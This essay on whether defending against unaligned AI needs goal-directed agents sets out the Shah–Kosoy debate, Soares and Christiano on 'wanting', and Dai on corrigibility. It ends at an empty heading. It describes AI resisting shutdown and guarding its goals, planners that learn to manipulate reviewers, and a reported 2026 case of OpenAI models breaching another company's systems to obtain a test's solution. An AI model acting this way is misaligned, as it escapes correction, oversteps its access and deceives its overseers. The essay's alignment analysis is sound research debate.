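# Whether defending against unaligned AI requires goal-directed AI agents

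## Goal-directed AI, unaligned AI and what a defense means

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Its researchers worry most about *unaligned* AI, meaning systems that pursue outcomes their developers and the public do not want, and that may become capable enough to achieve them. Defending against such systems might require AI that pursues goals of its own, or capable systems without goals might be enough, working alongside people and institutions.

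The question matters because goal-directed AI is both the main feared source of danger and a proposed remedy. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, by the alignment researcher Rohin Shah (2018), presents the "Misspecified Goal Argument" that a very intelligent AI will be able to make long-term plans to achieve its goals, and that if those goals are even slightly wrong, the plans will work against people. A commenter on the essay argued that some people will be tempted to build artificial agents that are better than humans at achieving goals, and that the most obvious way for everyone else to compete with those agents, or defend against them, is to build their own. Another commenter guessed that systems that are not primarily goal-directed could defend well, especially if they came first and kept goal-directed ones from gaining power.

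Neither commenter offered evidence, but the question matters because a defense that needs goal-directed AI cannot work until someone learns to give a very capable system the right goals. If a defense can do without goal-directed AI, there may be a way to postpone that problem.

### What makes a system goal-directed

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defines a goal-directed system as one "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely". Shah gives a more mechanical working description, in which a system that searches over possible actions and chooses the one that best achieves some measure of "goodness" will usually be goal-directed.

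The qualifier "usually" is needed because a program that searches for actions whose names begin with the letter A also has a measure of goodness, but few people would call that a goal. Explicit search is also not necessary for having a goal, since many humans pursue goals that are not written in their brains for them to consult.

Shah illustrates goal-directedness with two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One uses the minimax algorithm, which works out the best move from the board and the rules, assuming the opponent will also reply with the best move. The other looks up its move in a giant table that covers every position. They play identically. But if the rules are reversed, so that whoever gets three in a row loses, the minimax program still plays perfectly, while the table program loses to almost anyone. On this account, a system is goal-directed if, for some goal, an observer can predict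 what the system will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve that goal. "Human well-being" counts as a goal, but "follow this particular list of moves" does not. Shah admits to having no theory of what separates the two and relies on intuition.

People disagree about whether a system is goal-directed if it takes its goals from another agent. Shah's essay does not count a system as goal-directed if it behaves that way only because it looks to another agent, as an AI would if it did whatever a person would approve of. A commenter asked in what sense "do what this other agent likes" is not a goal. Another participant had changed their mind and would no longer call such systems "not goal-directed", but still saw an important difference between them and systems that have their own goals.

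When people predict a system's behavior from a goal, they may have discovered something about the system, or they may only lack a better model of it. Shah's example is OpenAI Five, a program that plays a team video game. A newcomer can only predict that it will try to win. Someone who knows that it learned by playing against itself can also predict that it will handle certain tactics badly, such as standing still to turn invisible, because it has probably never met them. If people say a system has a goal only because they lack a better model of it, the goal is a weak basis for forecasting what a far more capable system would do.

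### Five tests and three cases

Writers on goal-directedness, drawing on philosophy, neuroscience and machine learning, often cite five features that a good account of it should capture. These features serve as rough tests.

The first is that the range of possible *goals must be restricted*. Otherwise every system would count as goal-directed, because any behavior maximizes something. For the exact history *h\** that a system produces, we can define a utility function (a rule that assigns a number to each possible history) so that *U*(*h\**) = 1 and *U*(*h*) = 0 for every other history. The system is then a perfect maximizer of *U*, and the same construction works for a falling rock. A goal therefore has to be simpler or more natural than a record of everything that happened.

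*Explainability* concerns how useful a system's goal is for predicting its behavior. The more goal-directed the system is, the more an observer gains by explaining it through its goal instead of its mechanism. Physics explains the flight of a soccer ball well enough, but the player who kicked it is easier to understand as someone trying to score. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining things the intentional stance. People adopt it almost too easily, even toward simple machines. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) gives the example of someone remarking that a vending machine is taking a long time to think about their hot chocolate.

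The reversed game of tic-tac-toe illustrates *generalization*. A goal-directed system adapts when its surroundings change so that it keeps working toward the same goal. Neuroscientists have long made a similar distinction between habits, which are quick and take little effort but are inflexible, and goal-directed control, which takes more effort but still works when conditions change.

*Far-sightedness* is how far ahead a system looks in choosing what to do. It matters mostly to alignment researchers, because the dangers they worry about arise mainly over long periods. A psychologist would call an animal goal-directed even if it looked only a few seconds ahead.

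The fifth test, *competence*, covers ability and efficiency. A system needs some minimal ability to reach its goal, or nobody could tell what the goal was. Beyond that point, success is a poor guide to how goal-directed the system is, since a weak chess player aims to win just as much as a grandmaster does. Efficiency is a better guide, because a more goal-directed system should waste fewer steps.

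All of these are matters of degree, and researchers have begun trying to measure them in trained models. Three cases show how the scores can differ from one another.

| Test | Route planner | Chess engine | AI running a company (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted goals | Shortest travel time, stated explicitly | Winning the game, stated explicitly | Something like long-run profit; hard to state without error |
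| Explainability | "It picks the fastest road" predicts well, but so does the algorithm | Few observers can foresee its moves; most can foresee that it will win | The goal may be the only practical basis for prediction |
| Generalization | Reroutes around traffic, within its map | Handles positions nobody has played, within the rules it has | Has to cope with new laws, rivals and markets |
| Far-sightedness | One trip | One game | Years |
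| Competence | Efficient at a narrow task | Superhuman at a narrow task | Efficient across many tasks |

The chess engine does well on most of the tests, and almost nobody fears it. The company AI differs in the scope of its goal, which extends across the open world and over years, so nearly anything might turn out to be a useful means of achieving it. A small design change would lower the company AI's score: managers could give it new instructions each morning, and it could plan only as far as the evening. It could then do much of the same work, although very powerful planning over a single day might still be dangerous.

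### Convergent instrumental subgoals

Chess is also the standard example of why long-term goals cause alarm. Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that, unless its designers took special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, even if nobody had programmed it to do so. Omohundro (2016) summarized the reasoning in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*: if the robot's goal is to play good chess, and it can't play when it is off, then it should try to stay on.

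Aims of this kind are called *convergent instrumental subgoals*: instrumental because they serve a further goal, and convergent because almost any further goal would do. The reasoning about the off switch is the same if the goal is curing a disease or making paperclips instead of chess. Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such aims because attaining them makes success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations. If so, an observer could predict something about a system while knowing almost nothing about its final goal.

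Bostrom avoids Omohundro's word "drives" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file their tax returns for instrumental reasons, not because they have a drive to do it. Similarly, a system could place no intrinsic value on its own survival and still have reason to secure it. Because software can copy itself, the survival of a particular machine or program may matter less than the survival of the goal. Bostrom therefore also expects such a system to guard against changes to its final goals.

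The reasoning holds only under certain conditions, which is why real chess engines do not behave like Omohundro's robot. The goal must extend some way into the future. The system must also be able to represent the relevant means, and an engine that models only a chessboard has no representation of an off switch or of the other programs on its computer. The content of the goal matters too, since a system whose overriding goal was to remain under human control would have little reason to seize power. Shah accordingly treats the pursuit of power and resources as a consequence of goal-directedness, not part of its definition, and thinks it possible in principle to build an intelligent agent that accumulates neither. How far the thesis holds in general is an open question, which the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has examined using decision theory.

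AI systems do not always need long-term goals to cause harm. In July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI models whose safeguards the company had deliberately reduced for an evaluation went to "extreme lengths" to obtain the test's solution, and breached another company's systems in the process. The goal was narrow and short-term, but unauthorized access was a useful step toward it. Shah's 2018 remark that existing AI systems were particularly bad at generalizing to new situations also looks dated after this episode.

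### Four properties that people run together

Talk of "powerful AI" tends to bundle together several things that can occur separately.

Bostrom uses *intelligence* to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning in general, whatever its purpose. His orthogonality thesis holds that a system's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goal could be. Even a brilliant system could have the sole aim of counting the grains of sand on a particular island, because a search for the best means works equally well for any end. The thesis is a claim about logical possibility, so it does not show that all combinations of intelligence and goals are equally easy to build, or that every intelligent system must have a final goal.

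*Planning* is the narrower ability to compose possible sequences of actions and compare them. Bostrom counts it as part of intelligence, but a system can be very capable without it. For example, the human visual system makes difficult inferences without planning. A system can also plan well but do little else, as a route planner does.

*Autonomy* means acting in an environment over many steps without a person approving each one. A thermostat is autonomous in this sense, though it doesn't plan. People often call autonomous systems "agents", and on some accounts an agent need not be goal-directed. For instance, a system that has learned to imitate a human worker acts on its own, but whatever goals show in its behavior come from the worker.

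A system has *long-term goals* if it selects actions because of their outcomes far in the future. Such a system can be a concern even without autonomy. For example, a system that could only write advice, but chose its words for their effect on the world ten years later, might steer its readers toward an outcome they never asked for.

The case for convergent subgoals depends mainly on the last of these properties. Intelligence and planning affect how well a system could pursue such subgoals, and autonomy affects how directly. It is much less clear whether the properties stay separable at very high levels of ability. This question is central to a disagreement between Shah and another alignment researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, over whether a defense needs goal-directed AI.

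### What "defense" can mean

A defense system, in the broadest sense, is any arrangement of AI, people and institutions that keeps unaligned AI from gaining lasting control or causing a catastrophe. This definition covers tasks that vary greatly in difficulty.

One of the more modest forms of defense is ordinary repair after an attack. The Economist's *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet* describes how OpenAI responded to the breach of July 2026. The company told the developer of the affected software about the flaws OpenAI's models had found, and gave the breached company access to models with stronger cybersecurity skills. It also tightened its own controls, which slowed its research somewhat. Measures like these depend on the victim surviving the attack and being able to learn from it.

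A more demanding aim is to stop any unaligned system from gaining a *strategic advantage*, meaning enough superiority in capability or resources to impose its will on everyone else. Defenders with this aim could tolerate many smaller failures if they noticed each one in time and kept enough strength in reserve to respond. The most demanding aim is to prevent anyone from building a dangerous system for as long as such systems remain possible. That might involve controls on computing hardware or very large-scale surveillance, and one lapse could defeat it.

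These aims differ in how capable an opponent they assume, how long the protection has to last, how many mistakes it can tolerate and how much they leave to people. In the discussion of Shah's essay, one commenter warned that humans "are not generally safe agents" and that AI systems that merely assist them could quickly push them into situations where their judgment is no longer reliable. A defense could therefore keep every unaligned system in check and still fail because of the people who run it.

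## The argument that a defense needs goal-directed planning

Vanessa Kosoy, who left a career in software to work on a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, made the case for goal-directed defenses in a review of one of Shah's essays. The essay argues that theorems about rational choice do not show that an intelligent system must have goals. Kosoy accepted this, but rejected what she took to be Shah's wider thesis, that alignment researchers should dispense with goal-directed AI altogether. Her reasons amount to the following argument:

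1. Someone may build a dangerous unaligned AI, so it is not enough for everyone else to build AI that does no harm. People also need protection.
2. Protection requires very sophisticated long-term plans of action in the physical world, which may involve changing the world in extreme ways.
3. People cannot make good enough plans of this kind on their own, so AI has to make them.
4. The ability to generate such plans is almost by definition goal-directed.
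5. A defense therefore needs powerful goal-directed AI, or would at least benefit greatly from it.

The review does not state premises 1 and 3, but Kosoy gave both in an interview with Will Petillo. She said that an algorithm that does nothing is perfectly safe but does not solve the problem, because other people can still build a dangerous one. She also said that a defense system needs superhuman ability to model the world and to make complex long-term plans from those models.

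Premise 4 depends on how "agent" is defined. In the interview, Kosoy uses "agent" to mean a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world and uses them to make long-term plans for achieving those goals. By that definition, a long-term planner is very nearly an agent already. Grace's definition concerns what a system consistently does, so a program that writes out a plan and then stops may not qualify. Shah replied to Kosoy that the ability to plan does not imply having goals, but agreed that people will want AI that can find actions with good long-term consequences. Shah and Kosoy therefore agree on much of what a defense has to work out, but disagree about what kind of system could do it.

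Premises 2 and 3 are empirical, but nobody has tested them, and it is hard to see how anyone could before encountering the kind of AI in question. Whether premise 2 holds also depends on what the defense is meant to do. Repairing a breach and tightening controls afterwards takes weeks of competent work. Preventing anyone from ever building a dangerous system seems much closer to the task Kosoy has in mind, and she compares it to Bostrom's case for mass surveillance.

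As for premise 3, institutions have carried out very long plans without superhuman help. The eradication of smallpox is one example, although a virus cannot plan around a vaccination campaign. Kosoy doubts that people could do a large share of the planning and still compete with fully autonomous planners. She thinks planning does not divide into a hard part and an easy part that people and machines could share efficiently.

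### Necessary, or only very desirable

Kosoy concludes that powerful goal-directed agents seem "necessary or at least very desirable" for a defense. The claim that they are necessary is much stronger, because a single adequate defense without them would refute it. If they are only very desirable, a defense without them might still work, but it would be slower, weaker or more expensive.

Kosoy also says that if people could design powerful agents with the goals they want, those agents would protect them from unaligned AI and solve their other problems. This supports only the weaker claim that well-aligned goal-directed AI would be enough for a defense. It leaves open whether something else would also be enough.

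The difference matters when the AI might be given the wrong goals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a goal-directed defense would succeed 95% of the time if its goals were right, but that there is a 20% chance of getting them wrong, with disastrous results. Its overall chance of success is 0.95 × 0.80 = 76%. Suppose also that a weaker defense, without goal-directed planning, would succeed 80% of the time if it caused no disaster itself, and that it has a 2% chance of causing one. Its overall chance of success is 0.80 × 0.98 = 78%, so it is the better choice. If goal-directed AI were necessary, the weaker defense's chance of success would be close to zero, and the goal-directed defense would be the better choice despite its risk.

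Kosoy restated her position more broadly in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of her research program. She argues that if researchers do not understand some aspect of intelligent agency, any AI they design without it is "probably insufficient to protect humanity". If the AI does have it, nobody will understand why or how, and the AI is probably unaligned, because alignment is a small target and designers who overlook a phenomenon are likely to miss that target.

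The claim that a system is insufficient if it lacks any aspect of agency goes further than the original argument. The same overview lists as an open problem how an agent can value things it never observes, such as the number of people who have malaria. A defense that only had to watch for intrusions and report them to people might not need that ability. To show that a defense does need it, Kosoy would have to say what the defense must do and why that task requires the ability.

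However, Kosoy does not think that a defense needs an AI with a fixed final goal. She distinguishes strong from weak goal-directedness. Her example of the weak kind is her own design, Dialogic Reinforcement Learning, in which the AI learns what its user wants by asking questions. The system has no fixed preferences, and its beliefs are not consistent over time, but it still makes long-term plans in the physical world. Kosoy expects aligned AI to be only weakly goal-directed, because people are only weakly goal-directed themselves. She still thinks researchers should study the strong kind, because it is simpler and helps them understand the weak kind.

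### Long tasks and persistent behavior

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organizations to study the dangers of advanced AI, made an argument in 2023 that could support premise 4 without relying on a definition. At the time, AI was bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and showed little sign of wanting anything. Soares claimed that these were more or less the same fact.

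Soares uses "wanting" to mean only a pattern of behavior, in which a system keeps returning to some target despite obstacles. Nobody thinks an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might think so of one that threw out the oranges in its jug, went to the pantry for apples and then found a socket, whatever was going on inside it.

Unexpected events disrupt every long plan. A system that switched to a new target after each setback would rarely reach any of them, so a system that succeeds at long tasks probably has a strong tendency to return to its target.

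Writing out the whole plan in advance does not avoid the problem. A complete plan for a series of biology experiments would need a branch for every possible result. A surprising result often requires rethinking the theory, so the planner would have to do that rethinking for huge numbers of results that never occur. Keeping a reasoner running to respond to the actual results takes far less work.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that this sense of "wanting" is too weak to support the usual warnings about AI. Language models can already suggest ways around obstacles to whatever goal a user gives them, so users control what the models "want". The usual warnings concern goals that people cannot change or even detect. Christiano accused Soares of switching from one meaning to the other.

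Another participant described how a system might complete a long project without any part of it having a long-term goal. Suppose a company wants an AI to work toward an objective for six months. Periodically, a person reviews an hour of its actions and rates how promising they look for the objective, and the company trains the AI on those ratings alone. The AI learns to take actions that a reviewer would consider promising, and the reviewers judge how those actions serve the six-month objective. This might make the AI less effective, since the reviewers would sometimes misjudge what works, but the AI would have less reason to care about the final outcome for its own sake.

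A defender of Soares replied that the claim was only that ability on long tasks goes together with wanting things. Whether people can see and control those wants, the defender said, is a separate question. The defender agreed that the outlook would be much better if people could keep reading the reasoning of very capable systems and see what those systems were aiming at.

With the claim narrowed this way, Soares's argument shows that a system good at long tasks will probably be persistent within a task, but not that it has a final goal that stays the same across tasks. Persistence within a task can be dangerous on its own, as in the breach of July 2026, when OpenAI's models were only trying to get the solution to a test.

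Soares also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that a system may settle on a different target from the one its developers trained it for. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans invented birth control. If the same happened with AI, a new instruction might not change what the system was actually pursuing. Christiano also expects more capable systems to be more likely to want things, such as the reward they received in training, but he attributes this to general competence and sees no special connection with the length of the tasks.

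The difference between persistence and a final goal shrinks when the task has no natural end. An AI that spends a week looking for flaws in a company's software can be very persistent and then stop. An AI told to keep humanity safe from unaligned AI for as long as the danger lasts persists for decades, and it could see attempts to change its instructions as obstacles. A defense like this would have most of the features that worry Soares, even if the AI would drop the task as soon as someone gave it a different one.

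A defense has to keep pursuing its purpose after each setback, but the AI itself does not have to. An agency with a permanent mandate could keep pursuing that purpose while using AI for shorter tasks. Soares's argument applies to the defense as a whole and does not establish which part of it must hold the long-term aim.

One critic asked for predictions that could prove Soares wrong and offered one. The critic gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI could write novels that did at least as well with blinded judges as novels picked at random from an American bookstore. If it could, the critic gave an 85% chance that an AI about as tool-like as GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could do it. That date has passed, but the quality of the novels would not settle the dispute, because nobody had agreed on how to measure "tool-like". Another participant thought the disagreement was almost entirely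 about that measurement.

### Efficiency

Even if a defense without goal-directed AI is possible, it may be too weak or too slow to compete. A search for whatever best achieves a goal can find solutions that no person would have thought of. Shah's example is move 37, which startled experts when the Go program AlphaGo played it against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Shah considers goal-directed behavior one of the few known ways for AI to exceed human performance. Kosoy has a related doubt about systems that learn by imitating people. Because superhuman planning is far outside the examples they learn from, Kosoy finds it very unclear whether they would still behave well when planning at that level.

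AlphaGo had advantages that a defender in the real world would lack. It had the exact rules of Go, could play against itself millions of times, and got a clear result from every game. Shah pointed out that it would be hard to train an AI chief executive this way, because the AI would need to run companies from start to finish many times. Practice would be even harder to get for a defense against powerful unaligned AI, because people might not survive the first loss. A defender would have to plan with a learned model of the world, and the model's accuracy would limit the quality of its search.

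Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in alignment debates, framed the efficiency argument around competition in a comment on Shah's *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019). He argued that developers who use a goal-directed design get efficiency "for free" and have to make it safe, while those who use an alternative have to achieve efficiency and safety at once, and competitive pressure may push them back toward something close to a goal-directed design. Developers of language models have since moved in roughly this direction. They first trained models to imitate human text, and now also reward them for correct answers on tasks that a program can check.

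Shah replied that an AI with some chance of causing a catastrophe makes little economic sense, so a safer alternative wouldn't have to perform as well to be worth choosing. People might still build the dangerous AI because they underestimate the risk or are racing each other, but Shah hoped to persuade everyone who mattered. Still, Shah considered Dai's point a significant argument for goal-directed AI.

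The reply is stronger for ordinary commerce than for defense. A company that expects to suffer from a catastrophe has a reason to accept a *competitiveness penalty*, meaning the extra time, cost or lost performance that comes with a safer design. An unaligned AI that is already operating has no such reason, and the defense has to work against it despite the penalty. The size of the penalty a defense could tolerate depends on its head start, its resources, and how capable an AI must be to overpower everyone else. Kosoy approaches this last question by describing three possible worlds.

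Developers may also be able to exceed human performance without a goal-directed AI. Shah suggested that they could reproduce human reasoning in software and run it for much longer than a person could think. Alternatively, perhaps only the combination of person and AI needs to be goal-directed, with the person supplying the goals. But Shah conceded that if the AI is much more intelligent than the person, handing it nearly all the decisions is probably most efficient, and the AI could then look mostly goal-directed.

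### An existing theory

Dai also argued that researchers already have a body of theory about goal-directed agents, and may one day be able to use it to reason rigorously about whether a particular design is safe. Christiano and others were trying to develop a theory of *corrigible* AI, meaning AI that helps people to oversee and correct it. They had no existing theory to build on, and Dai was unsure whether such a theory was possible.

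Shah did not find this very persuasive. He thought a formal solution would be preferable, but that there was probably no time to find one and an adequate informal solution would very likely be good enough. Dai answered that theory also helps people think clearly when they reason informally, and that corrigible agents were still very confusing to think about. Shah strongly agreed, and called this the biggest downside of trying to build AI that isn't goal-directed.

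The existing theory is a long way from certifying a real system. Its usual starting point is AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, updates on what it observes and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, even in principle. AIXI would also be unsafe, Kosoy told Petillo, unless someone gave it the right utility function, which is itself a hard problem.

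Two of the gaps that Kosoy describes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* bear on defense. The first concerns traps, which are mistakes that nobody can undo. Learning theorists often judge a method by its regret, which is how much less reward it collects than it could have by acting perfectly from the start. Suppose that in one possible world, action *A* leads permanently to a reward of 1 per step and action *B* leads permanently to 0, while in another world the rewards are swapped. If a learner's first choice is *A* with probability *p*, its expected regret over *T* steps is (1 − *p*)*T* in the first world and *pT* in the second. At least one of these is always *T*/2 or more. The learner cannot do well in both worlds, however long it runs, because it learns which world it is in only after making a permanent choice. The standard guarantees assume that there are no traps, so they don't apply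 to a defense against catastrophe, which is needed because some mistakes are permanent.

The other gap concerns opponents of similar ability. The standard theory assumes that the true description of the world is among the hypotheses the agent considers. That assumption usually fails if the world contains another agent of the same kind, because to predict the other agent exactly, the first would have to simulate it, including its simulation of the first, and so on forever. A defender facing a rival AI would have this problem.

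Kosoy has proposed ways to deal with both problems, but she wrote in 2023 that most of the work remained to be done. Her undated funding application, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, describes a two-person group that had spent about $400,000 in the past year and wanted to hire a third person. The application raised no money on the site where she posted it. Dai's advantage is therefore mostly a head start in research, and would matter for a defense only if the theory were ready in time.

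### Fallible overseers

Most alternatives to goal-directed AI keep people in charge of important decisions. Dai argued that such designs inherit human weaknesses: people's values drift, other people or AI systems can manipulate them, they cooperate badly, and others cannot easily tell what they are thinking or whether to trust them. An AI with the right goal of its own could avoid many of these problems. In another discussion, Dai added that a group of people could build an AI and all verify that it represented a combination of their values. They might trust it more than an AI controlled by a distant stranger. This could matter for a worldwide defense, since few countries would want a rival to run it.

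Shah replied that the goal has to come from people, so it should carry the same weaknesses. Dai suggested three sources that might avoid them: what idealized versions of people would want, a procedure for settling philosophical questions, or a set of values that people write down explicitly. Shah thought the alternatives to goal-directed AI could also use the first two. People could defer to their idealized selves, and could tell an AI with no goals of its own to follow the procedure. A written list of values would still come from fallible people, so Shah doubted it would avoid their weaknesses.

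Dai conceded that the philosophical procedure would help both approaches about equally, but maintained the point about idealized people. Someone might corrupt or manipulate the real people in charge before an AI was powerful enough to work out what their idealized selves would want. An AI whose final goal was already to defer to those idealized selves would still pursue that goal. Shah agreed that this could work, and that it was unclear whether AI without goals could do anything similar.

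This is Dai's best point for goal-directed defenses, because the AI would keep pursuing its goal even if the people overseeing it were corrupted. That persistence is also the most dangerous feature of such a design, since the AI would keep pursuing a mistaken goal even if sensible overseers tried to correct it. Despite these advantages, Dai considered goal-directed and other approaches about equally unpromising.

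### The AI that endangers people and the AI that saves them

A debate about "strong coherence" helps to separate two claims that the arguments so far can seem to establish together: that powerful AI will be goal-directed whatever anyone prefers, and that a defense must therefore be goal-directed too. A strongly coherent system is an extreme case of a goal-directed system, whose decisions look like an attempt to maximize the expected value of a single, fixed utility function. The writer who started the debate argued that humans, animals and existing AI systems are nothing like this, because their values shift with context and change over time. The writer concluded that alignment research may have worried too much about a kind of mind that rarely arises.

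Tamsin Leake, a co-founder of the research group Orthogonal, disagreed. Leake expects that if AI kills everyone, the AI responsible will be strongly coherent, and expects the same if AI saves everyone. Leake noted that these are separate predictions and could imagine giving up the first while keeping the second.

Most of Leake's reasons concern the threat. Leake argues that a strongly coherent AI is possible in theory, and that developers might be able to build one from existing methods with "a clever trick or two" and some self-improvement. Less coherent systems might push people out of power over 20 to 40 years, but Leake expects someone to find the trick within about five. Leake withheld some of the reasoning for fear of helping people build such a system, so outsiders cannot fully assess it. The original writer replied that such systems being possible does not mean anyone will build them,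 and did not accept the premise of an "AI that saves us".

The two predictions need different evidence. One successful project would be enough to create a strongly coherent threat, so showing that such a project is feasible helps Leake's case. To show that a defense must be strongly coherent, Leake would have to rule out every other adequate arrangement of AI, people and institutions. Evidence about the threat supports this conclusion only if a less coherent defense could not stop a strongly coherent AI, even if the defense had a head start, more computing power or control of the hardware. Shah's position illustrates how someone can accept the claim about the threat without accepting the one about the defense. He thinks superintelligent AI is quite likely to be goal-directed by default, because of economic pressure, and takes this as a reason to look for alternatives to goal-directed AI.

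Another participant expected the first very capable AI systems to be only loosely coherent, like people, and then to build strongly coherent successors, as people are now trying to do. If so, alignment work would have to succeed on the loosely coherent systems, and an early task of a defense would be to stop them from building successors that nobody could control. Kosoy's argument would still apply if that task required long-term planning, but the planner could be goal-directed in her weak sense, without a fixed final goal.

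## The argument that planning can be separated from pursuing goals

*Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) distinguishes two reasons people might expect powerful AI to have goals. The first is that intelligence implies having goals, which would make it impossible to build a very intelligent AI without them. The second is that people will probably choose to build AI that has goals, though they could choose differently.

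Shah rejects the claim that intelligence implies goals. A program can choose actions without rating their consequences, because someone wrote it to choose those actions, and he sees no reason why more intelligent programs couldn't do the same. A tic-tac-toe program that looks up its moves in a table is a small example. A table for defending a country would be impossibly large, though, so the example shows only that acting competently without goals is logically possible.

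Shah does expect people to build goal-directed systems by default. The tasks people want done are easy to phrase as goals, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, is an explicit attempt to build a maximizer. He gives less weight to the fact that humans, the only known generally intelligent beings, pursue goals. Humans are a single example, or one of a few if clever animals such as octopuses count, and AI developers do not have to copy evolution's blind search.

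Some people favor goal-directed AI because the outcome of its actions would be predictable. Similarly, someone playing chess against Magnus Carlsen cannot predict his moves but can predict that he will win. Shah finds this a strange reason to favor goal-directed AI, because if the goal is slightly wrong, the predictable outcome is a catastrophe.

Shah concludes that researchers should look for designs that have the abilities of goal-directed AI without the goals. He lists several candidates, including an AI that follows spoken orders with common sense, and a planner and an executor that each work for only an hour at a time. He notes that each candidate also has a version that maximizes something. The AI that follows orders, for example, might maximize its obedience, with a penalty for anything that people would reliably judge to be crazy. Shah does not want those versions, because a small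 error in the goal could again be disastrous. He wants the good behavior to come from how the system reasons, not from a goal that could be slightly wrong.

Shah argued only that nobody knew enough to rule out such a system, and did not claim to know how to build one. That is a good reason to do the research, but not to rely on its success, because a defense needs a system that works.

### Who holds the goal

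Even if a defense has to pursue a goal for years, the AI it uses may not have to. In one of Shah's examples, a person decides each morning what the AI should do, and the AI plans no further than that evening. Together they could complete an ambitious project over a year.

Suppose, for example, that a government wants to secure the software that controls its national power grid against hostile AI, and expects the work to take two years. Someone has to identify the controllers in use, repair their flaws, replace any controllers that can't be repaired, and avoid blackouts throughout. The government could use an autonomous agent, a planner whose plans engineers review and carry out, or an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions.

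| | Autonomous agent | Planner | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI produces | Purchases, repairs and software updates, which it carries out itself | A two-year plan, revised on request | Answers to separate questions, such as which controllers accept updates from anyone |
| Who keeps the two-year aim in view | The AI | The engineers, who request plans that serve it | The engineers, who also write the plan |
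| Who responds to surprises | The AI, immediately | The engineers, after requesting a new plan | The engineers, after asking more questions |

Each arrangement as a whole is goal-directed, because it works toward a secure grid for two years, but only the autonomous agent has to have that goal itself.

Kosoy had read Shah as wanting to dispense with goal-directedness altogether. Shah replied that he didn't think he had believed this when he wrote his essays, though he might have, and that he certainly didn't believe it any more. He now thought it plausible that some AI systems could lack goals of their own and still form a goal-directed whole with the person instructing them, though he admitted that it was not obvious how to create such systems. He also thought there was a good chance that people would build goal-directed AI anyway, partly because he had become more optimistic about reinforcement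 learning with large neural networks, so he wanted researchers to work on both AI with goals of its own and AI without them.

The remaining, narrower disagreement is about how much of the planning the AI has to do. Shah describes a scale that runs from a person giving the AI a new order every minute to a person telling it once to pursue forever whatever that person would want after ideal reflection. Developers can choose a point in between, giving up some performance to keep more of the goal with people rather than the AI. They can also use AI to help people give better feedback, and governments can regulate to reduce the competitive pressure to give up control.

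This works only if the AI drops a goal when the person does. Shah imagined an assistant that works toward one goal because its user does, and switches when the user switches. A commenter asked what would cause the assistant to switch, since a fixed neural network trained on examples of the user pursuing the old goal would probably keep pursuing it. Shah agreed, and said he had in mind a system that keeps learning from its user.

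The same applies to the power grid. If the government decides in month ten to spend the remaining money on the water supply, the engineers ask the planner for a different plan. The autonomous agent will stop working on the grid only if its developers succeeded in making it respond to such decisions.

### Google Maps and general intelligence

Shah's main example of planning without goals is Google Maps. It finds plans that, when people follow them, lead to outcomes they want, and it does not try to acquire resources or to avoid being turned off. The ability to plan is therefore not enough to produce the convergent subgoals that make goal-directed AI dangerous.

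Kosoy replied that Google Maps is not a relevant example, because it plans only within a map that people gave it. She was talking about *general intelligence*, by which she means the ability to build sophisticated models of the world, starting with about as little knowledge as a human does, or less. She doubts that anyone could create a reliable defense without general intelligence.

The power grid example partly supports her argument. Deciding the order in which to take 300 substations offline without causing a blackout is a problem like route planning. Engineers can describe the network and its limits, and a program can search for a good schedule. But they cannot describe flaws that nobody has found, or specify in advance how a hostile AI would respond to the repairs. Someone has to work those out, and people are less likely to manage that alone against a stronger opponent.

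Kosoy then argued that general intelligence brings convergent subgoals, because any sufficiently sophisticated model of the world implies that achieving them is useful. This does not easily follow. A good model of the power grid would imply that whoever holds all the passwords can secure it faster, but a system could know this without trying to get the passwords. To pursue the subgoal, it also has to choose its own actions because they help bring about some outcome. Shah had already said that whether a planner pursues such subgoals depends on how it finds its plans.

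However, the subgoals may still appear in the plan. Asked for the surest way to secure the grid, a planner might recommend giving one control center authority over every substation, since central control helps with almost any goal. The planner would gain nothing from this, but engineers who followed this advice would create an ideal target for an attacker. The advantage over an agent that takes control itself is that the engineers can read the recommendation and refuse.

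That improvement could disappear if the planner considers how people will react to its plans. A planner can rate a plan by what would happen if people carried it out, or by what would happen if the planner showed it to them. The second method favors persuasive plans, so it would reward hiding an unpopular step. In a discussion of one of Shah's essays, a commenter argued that outputting a plan is an action that affects the world. Another replied that a system could search through huge numbers of plans without evaluating the effects of showing one to people.

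Developers would want the planner to ignore those effects, but training might lead it to take them into account. If developers reward plans merely for sounding likely to succeed, they may get effective plans with intolerable side effects. If they reward only plans that reviewers like, the AI may learn to manipulate the reviewers. The oracle has the same problem if its developers reward answers that people find convincing.

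Shah and Kosoy also disagree about how many ways of planning there are. Shah doubts that anyone will find a single true algorithm for planning. Kosoy expects general intelligence to have a relatively simple core, which someone could describe in about 20 pages by building on other known algorithms, with later improvements adding detail. The disagreement matters because designers would have less freedom to leave out whatever makes planners dangerous if all very capable planners had to share one core, though Kosoy did not see how it was relevant. Neither offered evidence.

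### Who carries out the plan

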